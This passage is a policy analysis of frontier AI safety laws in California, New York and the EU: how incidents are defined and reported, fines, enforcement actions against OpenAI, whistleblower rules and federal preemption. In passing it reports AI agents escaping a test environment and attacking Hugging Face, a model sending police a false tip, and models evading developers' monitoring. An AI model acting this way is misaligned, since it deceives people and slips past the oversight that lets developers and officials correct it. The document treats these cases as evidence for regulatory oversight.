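The false tip was almost certainly not a critical safety incident, judging by the facts Anthropic disclosed. It injured nobody, and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. It may not have involved a frontier model, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models. The EU's rules probably wouldn't have required a report either, because a spam tip is neither a serious harm nor a serious cybersecurity breach. Some of the other cases could come closer to being reportable, particularly if Claude hid what it was doing from Anthropic's own monitoring.

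A shorter deadline would not have helped the police much. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company that takes two months to notice an incident and reports it the next day is on time. Hugging Face could discover a break-in on its own systems, but a police department that receives a strange tip is unlikely to work out that an AI model sent it. The department depends on the developer to check its records and disclose what happened.

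### Narrow and wide definitions

New York's legislature originally chose a much wider definition. Under the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, a "safety incident" included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, not only events in which it had done so. Burgher Gray gives the example of a model that acts autonomously "other than at the request of a user". The National Law Review also lists the escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a frontier model. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's categories.

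The Hugging Face event would probably have qualified under the old text. The models acted without being asked, OpenAI's controls failed, and the event suggested that a similar one could do much more damage. The developer would have had 72 hours to report it.

The main reason to include near misses is that they are more common than disasters. Suppose six developers each have ten escapes a year, and one escape in 300 causes serious injury. A state that required reports only of injuries would receive one every five years on average. If it required reports of every escape, it would receive 300 in the same period and could see which safeguards fail most often, and whether one company has many more failures than the others, well before anyone is hurt.

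A wide definition also has drawbacks. Read literally, "unauthorized use of a frontier model" could include someone using a friend's password, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would have many such cases. Even if companies only have to report cases that suggest serious danger, staff have to decide which cases those are, possibly while they are still trying to contain a real attack. Officials could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. Each report also gives lawyers and investigators something to use against the company, so the company will be tempted to write as little as possible.

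These are good arguments against a 72-hour deadline for every near miss, but they don't justify leaving near misses out. A law could require fast reports of serious harm and of any escape that reaches another organization's systems, and a quarterly summary of lesser failures. Large developers already send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk, which California could use for something similar, but SB 53 doesn't require those summaries to mention near misses. The Code has the same gap. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, but it calls for near-miss data only in reports about serious incidents that did happen.

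A wider definition would better serve California's own aims. The legislature wrote that incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Two models that escaped a test and attacked a company showed such capabilities, and SB 53 did not require a report. Because the law is mainly meant to give officials evidence for better rules, this gap is a more serious failure than it would be in a law meant only to punish harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect incidents of unauthorized access by models to become more frequent and consequential.

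The case for change has support beyond researchers. Senator Wiener said Newsom should have signed the senator's earlier, broader bill, and in August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### When candor costs more than silence

A duty to report what a company discovers can penalize the companies that look hardest for incidents. Suppose a model evades monitoring at two developers without hurting anyone. The more careful developer reviews its logs daily and finds the event within hours. Its safety staff conclude that the model deceived the company and that the behavior materially increases catastrophic risk. That conclusion meets the last condition of the states' deception category, so the developer must report the event. The report may reach an attorney general, who can ask whether the company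 followed its own framework.

The careless developer reviews its logs once a quarter and never writes an assessment. California's 15-day deadline has not started because the developer has not discovered anything. New York's reasonable-belief test is stricter, since a company that knows the facts cannot avoid reporting by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, but it still has to learn those facts. For months, only the careful developer has to account for the event, and the careless one may never have to if the event stays undiscovered.

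Differences between the laws add to the problem for companies that operate in several places. A developer might report a break-in to the AI Office within five days, because the Code mentions cyberattacks, and decide that SB 53 doesn't cover it. If California officials later disagree, the European report could show when the company knew, a record that wouldn't exist for a developer that sells only in the United States. A multinational company would be safest reporting everywhere by the earliest deadline, but it would then be telling some officials about events that their law may not cover.

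Several provisions make it less risky for companies to report incidents candidly. Reports to state authorities are exempt from public records laws. SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a company can publish an early account of an incident and correct it later. Large developers face fines for failing to report, and employees who manage the risk of these incidents can go to California's Attorney General if they believe the company has broken the law.

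The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 to help developers show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. The firm compares the approach to the EU's data protection rules, under which notifying the authorities of a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions.

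These protections do little about a company that avoids learning of incidents. The Code comes closest, because its signatories have agreed to track incidents and search outside sources for them. The state laws could add a similar duty, such as a minimum standard for keeping and reviewing records of what models do during tests and internal work. That would probably do more to put careful and careless developers on equal terms than cutting California's deadline from 15 days to three.

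## Who enforces the duties and what a violation costs

A shared duty gives a careful developer little protection if its rivals expect to break it unnoticed or pay a fine too small to matter. The three laws differ far more in enforcement than in what they require developers to write. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest fine for one violation is $1 million under SB 53 and $600 million under the EU's AI Act. By December 2026, the EU's AI Office had started questioning developers, and California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, though it sued under laws older than SB 53.

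### The enforcers and their powers

In California, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) collects the incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risk, but SB 53 gives it no power to fine anyone. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties. The Attorney General can sue when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

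SB 53 gives Attorney General Rob Bonta no inspectors and no right to test a model. To investigate a company, he has to use the general powers of his office, such as issuing subpoenas. If the company resists a subpoena, he has to ask a judge to enforce it. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, a rough indication of how many people the state can put on one case.

New York's Attorney General can also sue for penalties, but the RAISE Act adds a specialist regulator, the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS). From January 2027, the office will receive incident reports and the disclosure statements that large developers must file. It can also write rules, and could use them to specify what a framework must contain to describe a topic "in detail", which would leave developers less room to choose their own obligations.

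DFS supervises the state's banks and insurers, and since 2017 it has required them to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same period the RAISE Act allows for AI incidents. Judging whether a developer has tested a model properly for biological risks takes different skills, so the office will have to hire people who have them.

The AI Office has much wider powers than either state. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, wherever a company has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Act sets out how a case can develop:

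1. The AI Office requests documents or information.
2. If the answers do not settle whether the developer complies, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access through an interface or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to help.
3. The Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
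4. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties, disregards such an order or denies access for an evaluation. It must first give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

Refusing an information request is also punishable on its own, according to Stan. The Office can therefore punish a company for withholding evidence without proving that its model is dangerous, or even that its safety work fell short.

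Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. According to an earlier article by Stan, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. If the companies it supervises released 40 systemic-risk models a year, the unit would have less than one person-year per model to read the developer's report, run any tests and follow up on incidents, even if all 36 people worked on nothing else. That is probably enough to check documents and study a few models closely, but not to repeat every developer's tests. Outside experts can add some capacity, and the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

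| Law | Enforcers | Main powers | Maximum penalty | For a developer with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney General; Cal OES receives reports | Sue for civil penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Attorney General; AI office in DFS | Sue for civil penalties; write rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million |
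| EU AI Act | AI Office | Demand information, evaluate models, order changes, restrict a model, fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |

### What the maximum fines amount to

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation equals about 79 minutes. The EU's maximum is 3 percent of yearly revenue, which for this developer is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The developer would owe that much in California only after 600 violations, each penalized at the maximum.

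The state maximums are fixed sums, so they are a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. One million dollars is about 0.17 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $600 million a year, and 0.005 percent for one that earns $20 billion. In the EU, the alternative maximum of €15 million applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A fine of that size would be most of a year's revenue for a start-up that earns $20 million, which could not be fined under SB 53.

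The maximum penalty depends partly on how a court counts violations. SB 53 sets the maximum "per violation" but has no rule for counting violations. If a developer promised a test in its framework and skipped it for three models, a court might find one violation or three. New York's higher maximum applies to a "subsequent" violation, which could mean the second one in the same lawsuit or only one that follows an earlier judgment.

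These figures are also maximums. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and its first fine under these rules may be far below 3 percent. For many developers, the power to restrict a model in the EU is probably the greater threat, because they could lose the revenue from a whole market during the restriction. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials this power.

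### The first European requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative".

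Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", although Mätzler thought the contents were less simple. He concluded from them that the Office expects developers to have already worked out whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. It also expects them to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

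A request for information doesn't mean that the Office suspects a violation. This is an advantage for a common floor, because officials could question several competitors at about the same time and did not have to wait for one of them to have an accident. Officials can also use questions about Article 55 to test the position of a company like Meta, which did not sign the Code.

According to Mätzler, people outside the Office can alert it to problems through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may be a good source of reports, since they test models for their own purposes and would notice if a model behaved differently from its documentation.

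### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In the United States, people outside government have done much of the early checking. Anyone can compare a developer's public framework with what the developer publishes when it releases a model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice used such comparisons to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first accusation of an SB 53 violation in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI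 disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

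Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right as good practice, but the dispute also shows how a developer's control over its framework can weaken legal enforcement. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own framework, on a property that nobody can yet measure well. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

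The second accusation, made in September, is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to assessing each new model for four risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would put the model in one of three tiers, each with its own safeguards. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Since May, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them.

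OpenAI did publish assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. But the framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI had therefore published no such assessment for Astra, less than two months after disclosing that its models had escaped a test environment.

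OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". By that description, the newer framework is more a guide for regulators than a separate set of promises. This is hard to reconcile with the framework's commitment to assign tiers, particularly since Forlini describes the framework as the policy document that SB 53 requires.

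Whether OpenAI broke the law may depend on whether it assigned the tiers internally. If it assigned them without publishing them, it followed this part of its framework, but it might still have violated SB 53 if its system cards lacked the required summary of risk assessments. If it never assigned them, it broke its own framework, which is a violation in itself. Readers of the system cards can't tell which happened, but the Attorney General could find out with a subpoena.

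Harmful manipulation is one of the risks in the EU's Code but not one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53, so OpenAI could argue that California cannot enforce a promise about it. The argument would not apply to loss of control, which both the Code and SB 53 cover.

Even if the state won completely, the penalty would be small for a company of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would owe at most $3 million for three violations. If a court counted each of the four missing assessments separately for each of the three releases, the maximum for the resulting twelve violations would be $12 million, or a little over five hours of revenue. Under New York's law, if every violation after the first counted as a repeat, the maximum would be $7 million for three violations and $34 million for twelve.

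### California's subpoena and lawsuit

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was reportedly about to step up its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

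On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The front page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Public nuisances include activities that endanger the community's health or safety. Neither the front page nor the complaint's opening account of the case cites SB 53. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is also the amount in the Unfair Competition Law.

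The state is therefore not suing for SB 53's penalties. But it could argue that a breach of SB 53 is one of OpenAI's "unlawful" practices, because a business practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. If the court agreed, it would still impose the penalties of that older law.

The state mainly claims that the break-in was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after deliberately removing safeguards that it puts in its public products. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and it says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust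 monitoring.

Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is accurate, it shows a practical weakness in the state's position compared with the EU's, where the Commission could fine the company for an incomplete answer. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which reports under SB 53 apparently had not disclosed. Most of these events probably fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

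In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when its agents depart from their instructions. It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

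Several reasons could explain why Bonta chose the older laws. California had already said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a violation of SB 53, but that law covers only the policies in a company's published framework. Finally, SB 53 provides for civil penalties, whereas Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

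Each penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is small, but the total can be large. If a court counted only the 80 losses of control, two defendants each fined $2,500 for each one would owe $400,000 in total. But courts can also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh products. OpenAI has made its safety claims to a very large public, so the potential total is much greater than anything SB 53 is likely to produce, though it is hard to predict how a court would count those claims.

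This suggests that a developer in California faces greater legal risk under general law than under SB 53, the statute written for it. General law also reaches companies that SB 53 doesn't cover, because the Unfair Competition Law has no compute or revenue thresholds. But it is a poor way to create a common floor. A developer can't look up in advance which safeguards "unfair" competition requires, and an order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. If the court made OpenAI rebuild its test environments, the company would bear a cost that its competitors could avoid.

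Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have brought a private lawsuit that would treat competitors more equally. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups argue that all of them are building systems they can't reliably control, citing events including the false tip to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

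An order in this case could bind five of the main competitors at once. But the groups face more obstacles than the Attorney General does. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they themselves lost money or property, and a judge may be reluctant to design safety rules for an entire industry. The groups also cannot collect SB 53's penalties, because only the Attorney General can sue for them.

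### Whistleblowers

Officials depend heavily on people inside the companies for information, because the agencies are small and the laws rely on companies' own frameworks. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, a single employee might be able to supply the fact that would decide it.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly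 updates, and inform their officers and directors of reports every quarter.

If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the decision to fire or punish them. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

One criticism of SB 53 is that late amendments narrowed this protection. Earlier drafts protected employees in general, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks. The enacted definition leaves out an engineer who runs the company's servers and notices that a promised evaluation never took place. It also leaves out an outside specialist hired to attack the company's model, who may know more about its weaknesses than most of the company's staff.

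The narrowing weakens protection less than it first appears to, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. The engineer would probably have a claim under that law if the missing evaluation broke SB 53. The gap remains for contractors, and for employees outside the safety team who see a serious danger that breaks no law. The second group matters because SB 53 makes so few dangerous practices illegal. For example, an engineer who thinks the company's framework is recklessly weak has no violation to report if the company follows it exactly.

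The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so people in New York rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as reports of violations.

The EU's whistleblower protection covers the most people. Under the AI Act, the EU's Whistleblower Directive applies to reports of violations, and it protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work. They can report through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Signatories to the Code have also agreed not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

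Most of the people who build these models work in the United States. A safety researcher in San Francisco can send evidence to the AI Office, but European employment law probably would not protect them if the company then fired them. SB 53 might not protect them either, because its list of authorities to whom an employee can safely report does not include foreign ones. The researcher would be safer taking the evidence to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, even if only the AI Office could enforce the promise the company broke.

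## Overlap between the laws and the risk of federal preemption

A developer that sells worldwide must comply with laws from several legislatures, each enforced separately. These laws can still work as a common floor if companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere, or if compliance with one law counts as compliance with another. Developers already seem to follow some EU rules outside Europe. Formal recognition of compliance with another law is much rarer, and Congress may replace the state laws before such recognition becomes more common.

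### Following the strictest rule

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide when separate practices for each market would cost more than one strict practice. Safety testing fits this pattern because a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. Once it has tested the model for biological risks to satisfy the AI Office, it also has the results for its American release.

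A company can more easily vary its documents by jurisdiction, sending the AI Office a long report with sample outputs and publishing a few paragraphs for California. It can also stagger its release dates, because the Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the EU market but not before an American launch. If a rival is about to release a model, a developer could launch in the United States on 1 February, finish testing, and launch in Europe on 1 March. It would lose a month of European sales but avoid falling behind its rival at home.

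SB 53 partly closes this gap, perhaps unintentionally. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that includes its EU commitments in its California framework must also keep them for American releases. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework may be an example, because it covers harmful manipulation, a risk that only the EU rules require developers to address. But a company can avoid this by stating that certain commitments apply only in Europe.

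### What the laws recognize

SB 53 has a narrow recognition clause that lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules, according to the text that CounselStack reproduces. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to Cal OES. Meeting that standard then counts as meeting California's, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting these conditions.

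Because federal guidance documents qualify under SB 53, California could make a voluntary federal standard binding on the companies that choose it. But the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could lose some of the evidence it needs for its yearly summary of incidents.

New York's AI office can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

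These clauses don't cover frameworks, model reports or summaries of internal-use risk. They also don't cover foreign law, although OpenAI has asked states to accept compliance with the EU's rules. A developer that sends the AI Office a detailed report on a break-in can't count it toward compliance in California, and the AI Act doesn't count American compliance either. The state clauses have little effect for now because Congress has not passed an incident reporting law for frontier models.

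### One release in January 2027

Suppose a US developer with $10 billion in revenue has signed the whole Code and already sells frontier models. On Tuesday 26 January 2027, it releases a new model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in both the United States and the EU. It had revised its framework for the release and confirmed the revised framework on Monday 11 January.

| What the developer files or publishes | Where | When | Can one document serve several laws? |
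|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks of learning this, probably in 2026 | No |
| Disclosure statement | New York's AI office | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state under the new law | No |
| Revised framework, with reasons for the changes | AI Office; the developer's website for California and New York | AI Office by 18 January; website by 10 February | Yes, if it includes the Code's extra topics |
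| System card containing the states' transparency report | The developer's website | By 26 January | Yes, for the states |
| EU model report | AI Office | By 26 January, or by 16 February if the AI Office accepts an interim report | No, but the system card can reuse parts of it |
| Technical documentation and summary of training content | Documentation for the AI Office on request and for companies building on the model; summary for the public | By 26 January | No |
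| Summary of internal-use risk | Cal OES and New York's AI office | Normally every three months, regardless of the release | Yes, for both states |

Illinois should add little to this list in January 2027, because its framework and audit duties start a year later.

According to Gluck, New York's disclosure statement lists the developer's names, addresses, major owners and three points of contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other reported information changes. Failing to file, or filing false information, can cost $1,000 a day. The developers that file share the cost of running the program.

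The AI Office would have the revised framework eight days before the release. The American public might not see it until 15 days after.

A developer can meet most of California's and New York's paperwork requirements with one framework, one system card and one internal-use summary. The EU requires most of the remaining paperwork, and Congress cannot preempt EU law.

### The executive order and the courts

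So far the federal government has not displaced either state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

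The order does not excuse any developer from SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute. As of early December 2026, neither the task force nor any developer is known to have challenged either law in court.

In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farmers in other states. That ruling makes it harder to challenge SB 53 on the grounds that California is regulating the whole country's AI industry. The RAISE Act is probably even safer from this challenge, because it covers only models with a connection to New York.

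A free speech challenge may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. SB 53 also makes companies describe their own policies. The state could reply that test results and security measures are much more factual than opinions about hate speech, but a judge might not see every part of a framework as factual.

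Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws. The main House proposals since then would require more of developers than that phrase suggests.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, submit to third-party audits, and report incidents to federal and state regulators, as the *Frequently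 Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office explains.

The same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished.

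Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger draft bill that would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from Reuters in mid-September, when no text was public. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

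Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in a House with a Democratic majority.

### Trump's self-policing accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump said he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord to "self-police" AI development. The accord will include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The administration had already created a separate voluntary framework for companies to let the government preview powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

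The accord between the president and some companies leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act unchanged because it is not a statute. It could give California more to enforce, since SB 53 requires large developers to carry out any of the promised reviews that they write into their published frameworks. A developer that leaves the reviews out can abandon them with much less legal risk.

### The EU's AI Omnibus

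The EU has also been revising its law, but the changes affect these developers less. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. It delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, by a year or more. It keeps the safety duties in Article 55 and does not delay their enforcement.

The proposal puts the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the same officials could examine both a model and the chatbot that runs on it.

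### The case for and against a single federal rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that one national standard would be cheaper than differing state laws. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on the group's own assumptions.

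Very few of the 131 are frontier safety laws, so these numbers are weak evidence about laws of that kind. In the January example, removing the state laws would save the developer some filings but hardly any testing. The patchwork could get worse if more states pass their own versions, but so far New York and Illinois have mostly copied California.

A stronger argument is that Congress could set a more uniform floor than the states have. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, according to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). A federal law would also cover a laboratory in Texas with no connection to New York.

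The bill may also improve incident reporting. Its summary lists theft of model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents without mentioning death or injury. If the final text matches that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. California could then designate the federal rule under its own recognition clause, because it allows stricter standards.

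The case against early preemption is mainly that Congress could displace state laws before writing its own rules. Developers would then lose their existing duties under American law, and the federal rules might never follow. Even a bill that preempts state laws and provides for federal rules at the same time could leave a gap, since preemption might begin immediately while officials spend six months or more writing the minimum requirements.

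*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state AI laws. CSIS sees the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. For example, Illinois's first round of audits in 2028 could show Congress whether audits catch broken promises, but a federal ceiling enacted in 2027 could stop those audits from taking place.

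Floor preemption would avoid most of these problems, though companies would still have to follow any stricter state laws. Under the racing argument, even a federal law with a ceiling could be better than the current state laws if its requirements were stricter, at least until they became outdated.

### Uncertainty and long-term investment

A developer can write a safety framework in a few months and won't lose much if Congress later preempts the law that required it. Other safety work, such as building a secure test environment or training a team of evaluators, brings benefits over years. How much a company invests in that work depends partly on how long it expects the duties to last.

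Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a testing facility that would save it $20 million a year in compliance costs, as long as the law stays in force. Over five years the facility saves $100 million, a net gain of $50 million. Now suppose the law is certain to last through the first year, but after that there is a 30 percent chance each year that Congress replaces it with nothing comparable. Ignoring interest, the expected saving is:

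$20 million × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴) ≈ $55 million

The expected gain falls to about $5 million. At a 40 percent yearly chance, the expected saving is about $46 million, and the facility loses money. A developer in this position might never build the facility and instead comply fully by paying outside testers for each release. It would also have reason to wonder whether its rivals were investing, since they face the same uncertainty.

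The effect is weaker if the developer expects a replacement law with similar or stronger duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan as writing that AI policy "can only be built to last if it’s written by both parties". European duties also make the investment safer for companies that sell there. Developers that sell only in the United States are the most affected, and the most exposed work is on purely internal models, where SB 53's duties go further than the EU's.

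Outside auditors face a similar choice. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, so audit firms have to hire and train specialists in 2027, while Congress may still be debating whether states can require audits. If firms wait for Congress to decide, there may be too few qualified auditors when Illinois or a federal law requires audits.

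## How developers responded to the laws

Developers have had to comply with these laws while trying to influence the laws that might replace them, and their compliance and lobbying do not always match. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but in 2026 asked California to strengthen it. Anthropic supported SB 53, then dropped its own promise to pause, and later circulated a federal bill that would have displaced the law.

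### Signing or refusing the European Code

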